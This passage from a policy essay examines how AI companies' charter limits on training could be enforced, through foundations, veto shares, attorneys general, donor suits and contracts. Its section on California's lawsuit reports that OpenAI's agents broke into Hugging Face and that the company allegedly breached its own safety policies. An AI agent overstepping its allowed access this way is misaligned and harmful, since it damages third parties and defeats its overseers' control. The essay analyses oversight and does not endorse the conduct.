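A charity that depends on one company's stock therefore has good reason to sell it, but if it sells a controlling stake, it loses its power over the company. The OpenAI Foundation, which has most of its wealth in OpenAI, could face the same pressure. Its special right to appoint directors would help it keep that power, if the right continued after the stock was sold.

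The trustees were trying to protect the school's money, and even a more selfless group might have made the same choice.

Fisher's success also shows that an outside enforcer can stop a deal while pursuing a goal the founder did not choose. He was running for governor at the time, and he argued mainly for the town, although the trust existed for the school. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charity and Children Suffer as Hershey's Board Fends Off Lucrative Merger Bid*, a hostile opinion piece, claims that he and the judge removed the ten trustees who had voted to sell. It accuses their replacements of putting the local economy first, for instance by spending $21 million on a struggling golf course.

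The trust never solved its original problem of having too much of its money in Hershey stock. By 2016, it had 81% of the votes, and the stock still made up more than two-thirds of its investments, Fortune (2016) reported. Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion bid from the food company Mondelez that year.

### Veto shares

Founders can avoid the conflict at Hershey by giving the votes and the money to different bodies. At both Bosch, the German engineering company, and Patagonia, the American clothing company, a charity owns nearly all the economic value and a separate body holds the votes.

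Smaller companies often use a simpler arrangement called a veto share or golden share. It is part of a movement called steward ownership, in which the people who run a company hold its votes but cannot sell control for their own profit. The Purpose Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, describes a structure in which these people hold 99% of the votes and an independent nonprofit holds the other 1%. The company's articles require the independent nonprofit's consent to a sale or a change in the protected principles. Impact Terms' *Steward Ownership* gives Ecosia, a German search engine, and Sharetribe, a Finnish software company, as examples.

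The arrangement can also work in a Delaware PBC. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2023) describes a version in which managers hold all the votes, investors receive all the profits, and a foundation holds the vetoes. Thomas sees it as a solution to mutual distrust. Managers fear that investors will abandon the mission, investors fear that managers will neglect profit, and neither has a legal guarantee from the other.

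No foundation is publicly known to have used a veto share to refuse a sale or a change of purpose. The veto may work so well that nobody asks, or founders may drop their plans after an informal "no". Perhaps no one has offered these companies enough money to make the decision difficult. Most of the companies are private, so even a formal refusal might never become public.

The veto holder, the Purpose Foundation, also may not be fully independent, because its council is elected by the entrepreneurs whose companies it protects. One entrepreneur who wanted to escape the rules would have little influence over the council, and the others would want the promise to remain credible. If many wanted looser rules at once, the foundation would face more pressure.

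If a foundation held a veto share in an AI company, the directors would need its consent to repeal a training ban. The share would do little to stop them from ignoring the ban, because the foundation would have to find out about the breach and then go to court.

### What the Danish research measures

Foundations own many large companies in northern Europe, so researchers can study far more cases than Reuters and Hershey. Denmark has more than 1,300 foundations, and about 400 of them own companies, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. The best known of these companies are the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg.

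Studies have generally found that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as comparable companies, or slightly better, on measures such as profitability and stock returns. Economists had reason to expect them to do worse, because a foundation's board usually chooses its own successors and cannot keep the profits, so nobody with money at stake is watching the managers.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) uses Danish data to compare companies owned by industrial foundations with companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundations kept their companies for longer and replaced managers less often. Their companies borrowed less, survived longer, and scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment.

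Some of these results follow almost automatically from the design. A founder who leaves a company to a foundation often intends the foundation never to sell it, so stable ownership is unsurprising. Founders also tend to leave foundations companies that are already successful, which are more likely to survive whoever owns them. Lower debt helps any company through a recession.

The findings suggest that foundations are careful about risks to their own companies. A foundation that intends to keep its stock forever has to account for disasters that a fund planning to sell early can ignore. But a longer horizon does not lower the level of risk at which the foundation would want a training run stopped. If the AI company were its only asset, that level would be as high as for any other investor who owned a single stock.

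We can't tell from a company's survival and profits whether the foundation that owns it would forbid something profitable but harmful. A foundation could own a brewery for a century, keep it solvent and spend the dividends on science, and we still wouldn't know whether it would stop the brewery from selling a popular product that harmed customers. To find out, researchers would need cases in which managers wanted to do something profitable and harmful and the foundation had the power to refuse.

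Data on safety violations or pollution would be a better guide than survival. Thomsen argues in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that foundation-owned companies can do better on social and environmental goals, but only with strong leadership and governance. Even a good average record might include companies whose foundations had too few votes to forbid anything. One study by Thomsen and David Schroeder counted a foundation as the owner if it was the largest owner and had at least 10% of the votes, according to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2022).

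### Blocking a deal or watching a laboratory

The trustees at Reuters and Hershey had the most influence over whether the company could be sold. A sale is a single event that the seller has to announce, and the buyer's lawyers will not let their client pay until everyone with a veto has agreed. A trustee can therefore block a sale by doing nothing, but has to act to stop a company that is already breaking a rule about its daily conduct.

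The Reuters trustees have been much less forceful about conduct. The 14 to 18 trustees need to meet only twice a year, though Reuters publishes more than 2 million stories in that time. Their duty is to ensure that the company follows the principles "to the extent possible", and Ellemann-Jensen admitted that the phrase was there to protect the trustees. He also said they were not an ombudsman or a court. They had long debated whether Breakingviews, Reuters' opinion service, was compatible with freedom from bias, without reaching a conclusion.

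In March 2018, an association concerned with Reuters asked the trustees to review a Thomson Reuters unit's contract to help the US immigration agency ICE track people. Former staff feared that the contract would damage Reuters' reputation and endanger its journalists. The trustees listened to senior editors and concluded that it had not affected editorial independence, according to The Baron's *ICE contract does no harm to Reuters* (2018).

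They may well have been right, because a separate business ran the contract. But they relied on a briefing from people inside the company and took about three months to answer, by which time an AI company could have finished a training run.

The dispute returned in 2026, when more than 200 employees urged the company not to renew a $22.8 million ICE contract (The Baron, *Thomson Reuters U.S. staff urge company to end immigration enforcement contract*, 2026). In June, a stockholder proposal to review the human rights effects of such work won about 3% of the vote (Arab News, *Shareholder challenge to Thomson Reuters over ICE contracts wins only slim support*, 2026). The trustees are not known to have intervened. They said in 2018 that they check whether Woodbridge plans to vote on each resolution in line with the principles, so they presumably considered this proposal.

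A training ban would require trustees to monitor conduct that is more technical than journalism and much less public, since outsiders cannot see a training run. Founders could make the trustees' job more like approving a sale by requiring their written consent before any run above a stated level. The trustees could then stop a run by refusing to sign, and the company could not defend a run by saying that they had not objected.

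The company could still start the training run without asking the trustees, or claim that the run fell below the level that requires their consent. In a sale, the buyer checks for consent because its own money is at risk. The nearest equivalent in AI is the cloud company that supplies the computing power. Its contract could make the extra capacity conditional on seeing the trustees' signature. Cloud companies earn more when training continues, so founders would have to negotiate this term early. It would not restrain a company that trained in its own data centers.

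A public release is easier to police because the company has to announce it and customers can see it. Trustees with no technical staff could probably enforce a ban on release fairly well, but they would be too late if the model did harm during training or internal use.

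## Can the right to sue be given to someone who owns no stock?

The Reuters trustees, the Hershey Trust and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust all own stock, which gives them some right to sue. A state attorney general can sue over a corporation's charter without owning any. Anyone else without stock needs some other basis for suing, such as a past donation, a statute or a contract with the company.

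### What an attorney general can do

A corporation gets its powers from a state, so the state can object when the corporation exceeds them. Section 124 lets Delaware's attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to stop a company from doing business that its charter does not authorize. Section 284 also lets the attorney general ask the court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. Revoking a charter over one training run would be far out of proportion, so the order to stop is the useful remedy. If the charter contained the flat prohibition from the first example, the attorney general would have to prove that the model was above the stated level and that no outside reviewer had examined it. The attorney general would not have to meet the ownership threshold and would lose no money if the share price fell.

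Attorneys general also supervise charities. Nobody owns a charity, and the people it is meant to help usually cannot sue it, so the state sues for them. The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit is to benefit all of humanity, so Delaware's attorney general is the legal representative of "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in California, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

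This second power covers how the OpenAI Foundation uses its control over the company. No charity controls Anthropic, so an attorney general would have to rely on Anthropic's charter or on laws that apply to every business.

Outsiders can ask an attorney general to act but cannot force one to. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". In California, a private person, called a relator, can also bring a charity case in the state's name, but only with the attorney general's permission. A relator can supply the money and lawyers that the state lacks.

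### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI could not safely restructure in 2025 while either attorney general objected. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent more than a year on her review and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. The two offices obtained 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. These include a rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, and the safety committee's power to halt a release.

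California's terms are in a memorandum between the attorney general, acting for the people of the state, and OpenAI's nonprofit. The San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a weakening of its own special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must also pay for experts the attorney general hires to review those changes. Senior managers must be available to meet with his office every quarter.

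The memorandum gives stockholders and the public no right to enforce its terms. OpenAI's lawyer signed it for the nonprofit and not separately for the company. If the company broke a term, Bonta's easiest option would be to ask the court to make the nonprofit use its powers, such as replacing directors. He would need further legal arguments to get an order against the company itself.

Not For Private Gain argues that both attorneys general could, in principle, intervene if the nonprofit failed to remove directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. That power would be valuable, but using it depends on proving why a committee made its decision. The notice rules and the money for experts do not help much with a training run, because they cover changes to who controls OpenAI.

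Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He overlooked the nonprofit board's firing of Altman in 2023, but Altman's return five days later supports Weissman's conclusion.

A later attorney general could also agree to release OpenAI from the memorandum, which does not require court approval for a release. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, so OpenAI may eventually deal with an official who never wanted the terms.

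### California sues OpenAI

Less than nine months after the restructuring, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena in September 2026, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

The attorney general's two claims, that OpenAI engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, rest on general state law, not on the memorandum. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own safety policies while assuring the public that it kept experimental models under strict control. A stockholder cannot enforce a published safety policy as if it were part of the charter, but an attorney general may be able to use the same policy to prove that a company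 misled people. That argument depends on the company hiding the breach, and it would be much weaker if OpenAI had openly dropped the policy.

Even a state with subpoena power had trouble finding out what happened. The complaint says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes that it was secretive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that the suit singled it out over something every major AI laboratory had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

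The fines might not trouble OpenAI. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted each of about 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it instead counted every customer OpenAI misled, the total could reach billions. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the conduct and change how it tests models, and those orders would matter more than the fines.

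### Does a state have nothing to lose?

An attorney general may own no stock in an AI company, but the state they work for has a financial interest similar to a stockholder's. California companies attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and according to budget projections, this money is helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

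If a court order cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, or $16.60 at the offer price, the company's 1.77 billion outstanding options would lose up to about $29 billion in value. If all the holders lived in California and paid its top income tax rate of 13.3%, the state would lose about $3.9 billion in tax. A governor would notice even half that loss, which is an upper estimate and covers only the options.

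California showed the same interest in 2025. The memorandum opens with OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first numbered term is a promise to keep both headquarters in the state. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, celebrated OpenAI's decision to stay incorporated in Delaware (*Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025), and Senator Chris Coons said that the agreement reinforced the state's position "at the forefront of corporate governance" (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Delaware gets a large part of its budget from the companies that incorporate there, and Texas wants them to incorporate in Texas instead.

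Bonta's lawsuit is good evidence that these interests do not always win, because he sued one of the two companies most responsible for the state's windfall. But he sued after an attack that made headlines around the world. He would face much less pressure to act over an unpublicized training run that broke a charter clause and harmed nobody.

Bonta also has few people for the job. The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides him, against a company that can hire as many as it wants. National politics is another obstacle, because President Trump opposes slowing AI down and signed an order in 2025 meant to block state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An attorney general who does act may also have other goals, as Pennsylvania's did when he opposed the Hershey sale mainly for the town's sake.

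### Musk's suit as a donor

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission although he was neither a stockholder nor a public official. He co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million through an intermediary, and left its board in 2018. He sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, and later added Microsoft as a defendant.

A donor to a charity normally gives up control of the money, and only the attorney general can object to how the charity uses it. Musk argued that he had given money to OpenAI for a specific purpose, which created a charitable trust that he could enforce. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial because it was unclear whether his gifts had created such a trust. In January 2026, she rejected the argument that Musk had lost his right to sue by giving through intermediaries and let the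 case go to trial, which is further than an ordinary member of the public could have got.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their verdict. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that he had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The cut-off dates for these main claims were August 2021 and August 2022, and the jury found that any harm to Musk had come earlier. Musk had testified that he did not understand what OpenAI had become until 2023.

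The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes a separate xAI appeal, over a claim that OpenAI stole trade secrets.

Time limits are a serious problem for anyone who sues a company for departing from its mission, because the departure can be gradual. OpenAI moved away from its nonprofit origins over several years, and a plaintiff who waits to be certain of a breach may sue too late. Suing in time is easier when the charter flatly prohibits something, because the breach happens on a specific date, although the company could still conceal it.

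### A plaintiff who owns a competitor

Musk started xAI in 2023, the same year he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. OpenAI's lawyer called his suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". OpenAI could also point out that in 2018 Musk proposed taking control himself, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by folding OpenAI into Tesla. That proposal is hard to reconcile with a principled objection to profit, though he might have trusted only himself with a for-profit OpenAI.

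His motive didn't affect the result, because he lost on timing. In some ways a rival is the enforcer that a charter restriction lacks, because it has the money to sue, understands the technology, and gains from the order that costs stockholders so much.

But the rival makes that gain whether the training run is dangerous or safe. A rival therefore has a reason to sue even when it thinks the company has obeyed its charter, and to settle if the company offers something it wants more, such as a license or a supply of chips. The remedy may also suit the rival better than the public. Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and an end to the 2025 restructuring. Winning all of that might have wrecked OpenAI and sent its customers to xAI, which had made no comparable promise to put its mission first.

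A judge can still stop a real breach when the plaintiff has bad motives. But relying on a rival to sue is dangerous, because it will drop the case when its business interests change. Founders who choose their own enforcer should rule out competitors and anyone competitors fund.

### Enforcers named in a company's articles

Musk also had to argue that he had a binding deal. OpenAI's lawyers said no agreement required the company to stay a pure nonprofit, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). Founders can avoid that dispute by naming an enforcer in writing, and some states have a law that provides for this.

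B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for good social and environmental conduct, drafted the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation as a template for state legislatures. It includes the benefit enforcement proceeding, the kind of suit that California and the District of Columbia let shareholders bring. Under the template, the company, a director, a shareholder with at least 2% of a class of shares, or an owner of at least 5% of a parent company can bring one. The articles of incorporation or bylaws can also give this right to "other persons." California, Illinois and Pennsylvania have adopted versions with this last clause.

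An AI company incorporated in one of those states could name a university institute or a safety nonprofit as an enforcer. It would have to do so in its articles, because directors can often change bylaws on their own. Shareholders could still remove the enforcer by amending the articles, so the founders would need a clause requiring the enforcer's consent to that change. The enforcer would bring a derivative suit and could not win money damages, but this matters little if it wants a court order.

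No company is publicly known to have named an outside enforcer this way. Articles are public records, but private companies usually don't publish their bylaws, so a few may have named one there. Founders have little reason to expose their companies to more lawsuits, and investors would have grounds to object.

Delaware's statute has no such clause, and under § 367 only stockholders who meet the ownership threshold can bring a balancing suit. Alexander (2016) chaired the committee of lawyers that recommends changes to Delaware's corporation law. In *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook*, he recalls that its members reacted badly when B Lab first approached them. They thought that regulation should protect society, and that broader duties would give directors too much discretion, which managers could abuse to fight off takeovers. The governor and secretary of state encouraged them to look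 again, and the 2013 statute followed. Alexander later joined B Lab, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account helps explain why such a committee would leave enforcement to stockholders.

A Delaware company could try copying the "other persons" clause into its charter, but its founders have to find another way to let an outsider with no stock sue. For a balancing suit, the clause would contradict § 367. A suit over a flat prohibition falls under § 124, which lists who may challenge an act beyond the company's power and does not include outsiders with no stock.

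| Arrangement | Who could cancel it | Who could fund the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a safety body | The company and the safety body together | The company, by paying in advance |
| Small debt with stockholder rights (§ 221) | Directors and stockholders by amending the charter, unless the lender has a veto | The company, through interest on the debt |
| Stockholder agreement (§ 122(18)) | The company and the stockholder who signed it | That stockholder, or the company if the agreement requires it |

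### A contract with a safety body

Suppose Anthropic signed a contract with an independent nonprofit and promised not to train a model above a stated level without an outside review. If Anthropic broke the promise, the nonprofit could sue as a party to the contract. It would not have to own shares, make a demand on the board, or prove that it represented the other stockholders.

California's memorandum with OpenAI already works roughly like this. It names a court, lets one side recover some of its costs, and can end only if both sides agree. The attorney general could get OpenAI to sign because it needed his consent to restructure. A nonprofit has less to bargain with, so the founders would have to want such a contract, probably early on, while they are still choosing investors.

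A nonprofit loses no money when the company trains a model in breach of the contract, so a court might award it one dollar in damages and let the training continue. The contract should therefore state that a breach causes irreparable harm and that the nonprofit is entitled to an order stopping it. Delaware judges often respect such clauses, although they are not bound to. The contract should also cover subsidiaries and partners, or the company could move the training to one of them.

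The company might argue that the contract was never valid, because Delaware law puts directors in charge of a company. In 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down much of an agreement that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis a veto over many of its board's decisions. The court distinguished agreements about who governs a company from ordinary commercial contracts, which often limit directors. Bank loans, for example, routinely bar the borrower from taking on more debt or selling certain assets. A promise not to train one kind of model looks similar to those loan terms, particularly if the nonprofit provides something in return, such as the safety review. A veto over the company's whole research program would look more like governance.

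The company and the nonprofit could agree to cancel the contract at any time, without asking the stockholders or telling the public. A nonprofit that depended on Anthropic for next year's budget might be persuaded to agree, so it would help to fund the nonprofit in advance. An endowment of $100 million that earned 4% would provide $4 million a year for engineers and lawyers, and it would cost Anthropic less than 0.01% of its value at the offer price. The founders could also write into the charter that the company has no power to train above the stated level unless the contract is in force. If the contract were cancelled, any stockholder could then enforce the ban on training above that level.

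### A lender with a stockholder's rights

Section 221 of Delaware's corporation law lets a charter give holders of the company's bonds or other debts the power to vote, the right to inspect records, and any other right that stockholders have. A company could therefore borrow $1,000 from a safety group and use its charter to give the group a stockholder's right to sue under § 124.

Section 221 of Delaware's corporation law is broad enough to let a charter give a lender the right to sue, but no AI company is known to have tried this, and a court might not treat a lender as "a stockholder" under § 124. The charter should list each right by name. Even then, the lender probably could not bring a balancing suit, because § 367 counts the shares that the plaintiffs own. Section 221 also lets a charter treat debt as stock when the law requires a stockholder vote, but that would not help the lender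 meet the requirement in § 367.

Debt gives its holder better incentives than stock does. Suppose the company gives the group a $100 million note in return for monitoring its training runs. The note pays 5% interest, or $5 million a year, which would fund the group's staff. If the company obeys its restriction, it will be worth $1.2 trillion in the earlier example and can easily pay. If it breaks the restriction and does well, the group still gets only its $5 million a year. If a disaster destroys the company, the group loses the note. At a 5% risk of disaster, that is an expected loss of $5 million, and avoiding it might justify the cost of a lawsuit. The group would want enforcement at almost any risk of disaster, while stockholders in the example wanted it only when the risk was above 20%.

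Ordinary lenders do enforce such promises, sometimes ruthlessly. In 2019, a hedge fund called Aurelius proved that Windstream, an American telephone company, had broken a promise to its bondholders when it spun off its network in 2015. Windstream filed for bankruptcy within two weeks. Aurelius had reportedly bought insurance that would pay out if Windstream defaulted, so it may have wanted the company to fail. An AI company could guard against this by barring the group from selling the note or betting against the company.

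Repaying the loan would end the lender's right to sue, so the note should run for decades and forbid early repayment. A charter amendment is the bigger threat. At Anthropic, directors could propose one that stripped lenders of their rights, and the founders could approve it with their 50.1% of the vote. To prevent this, the charter would have to give the lender a separate vote on any such amendment, which § 221 appears to allow. A merger or bankruptcy could still end the arrangement.

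### A stockholder agreement

Delaware's legislature responded to the Moelis decision within months by adding § 122(18). The section lets a company agree by contract with current or prospective stockholders not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of particular people or bodies, apparently including outsiders. An early investor such as Tallinn could have asked Anthropic for an agreement barring certain training runs unless a safety institute consented.

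This would remove most of the doubt about whether directors can agree to limit their own authority. The section does not allow a term that would be illegal in the charter. Directors who sign or break the agreement also still owe their usual duties, so a court could review their conduct.

The agreement is also easier to make than a charter restriction, and easier to undo, because the stockholders do not have to vote on it. If only Anthropic and the investor had signed, the two could quickly cancel it, and the institute could do nothing. If the founders had signed as the stockholders, they would be on both sides of the agreement. The institute should therefore sign too, with a veto over any change and its own right to sue. It could itself qualify as a "prospective" stockholder by agreeing to buy one share later.

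An investor has a reason to want such an agreement but less reason to pay for enforcing it. Once the stock is worth billions, enforcement would cost the investor far more in lost stock value than in legal fees. The agreement should make the company pay the institute's legal costs as they arise, because an institute that is reimbursed only after winning may never be able to afford to sue.

### Would outside enforcers abuse the power?

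Business owners have good reason to fear plaintiffs who have lost nothing. California's law against unfair business practices, which Bonta is using against OpenAI, once let anyone sue on the public's behalf. In the early 2000s, the Trevor Law Group used it to sue thousands of auto repair shops and restaurants over minor violations, then offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. The state's attorney general sued the firm under the same law, and its lawyers gave up their licenses. In 2004, voters limited private suits to people who had lost money or property. The four nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 will have to meet that test.

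The Trevor firm could do this because the law let anyone sue any kind of business and let the lawyers keep what they collected. A named enforcer is one body with one clause to enforce. If it brought frivolous cases, it would waste its budget and damage the reputation that got it the job. A contract could remove the remaining temptation by forbidding it to accept more than its legal costs in a settlement.

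The federal Clean Water Act has similar safeguards. Citizens can sue a polluter, but they must give 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the case. Any fines go to the Treasury. An AI company could adopt most of these rules, but a 60-day notice period would take up two-thirds of a three-month training run. Five days would give the company enough time to produce the reviewer's report if it had one.

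One case under that law also shows why leaving enforcement to the state can be unwise. Laidlaw, a waste company in South Carolina, exceeded its limit for discharging mercury into a river 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When Friends of the Earth and other groups gave notice that they would sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first. Laidlaw's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint, and the company paid the filing fee, then settled for $100,000. A federal judge decided that this was not diligent enforcement, let the groups' suit continue, and eventually imposed a penalty of $405,800. In 2000, the Supreme Court upheld the groups' right to sue.

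Something similar happened with a charity. In 1971, R. Brinkley Smithers promised a New York hospital $10 million to treat alcoholism. The hospital later diverted some of the money, and the attorney general reached a settlement that Smithers' widow thought too lenient. In 2001, a state appeals court let her sue because it considered a donor better placed than an attorney general to watch over a gift. These two striking cases may not be typical, but in both the outsider wanted more than the state did.

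Outsiders can fall under a company's influence too, and an AI safety group would face unusual pressure because its engineers may hope to work at the company and its donors may own the stock. Long terms, money paid in advance and a ban on taking jobs at the company for a few years would help. Founders could also name two enforcers with different funders and let either sue alone. That raises the risk of a needless suit, but the company can end one quickly if the clause is clear and it can produce the review.
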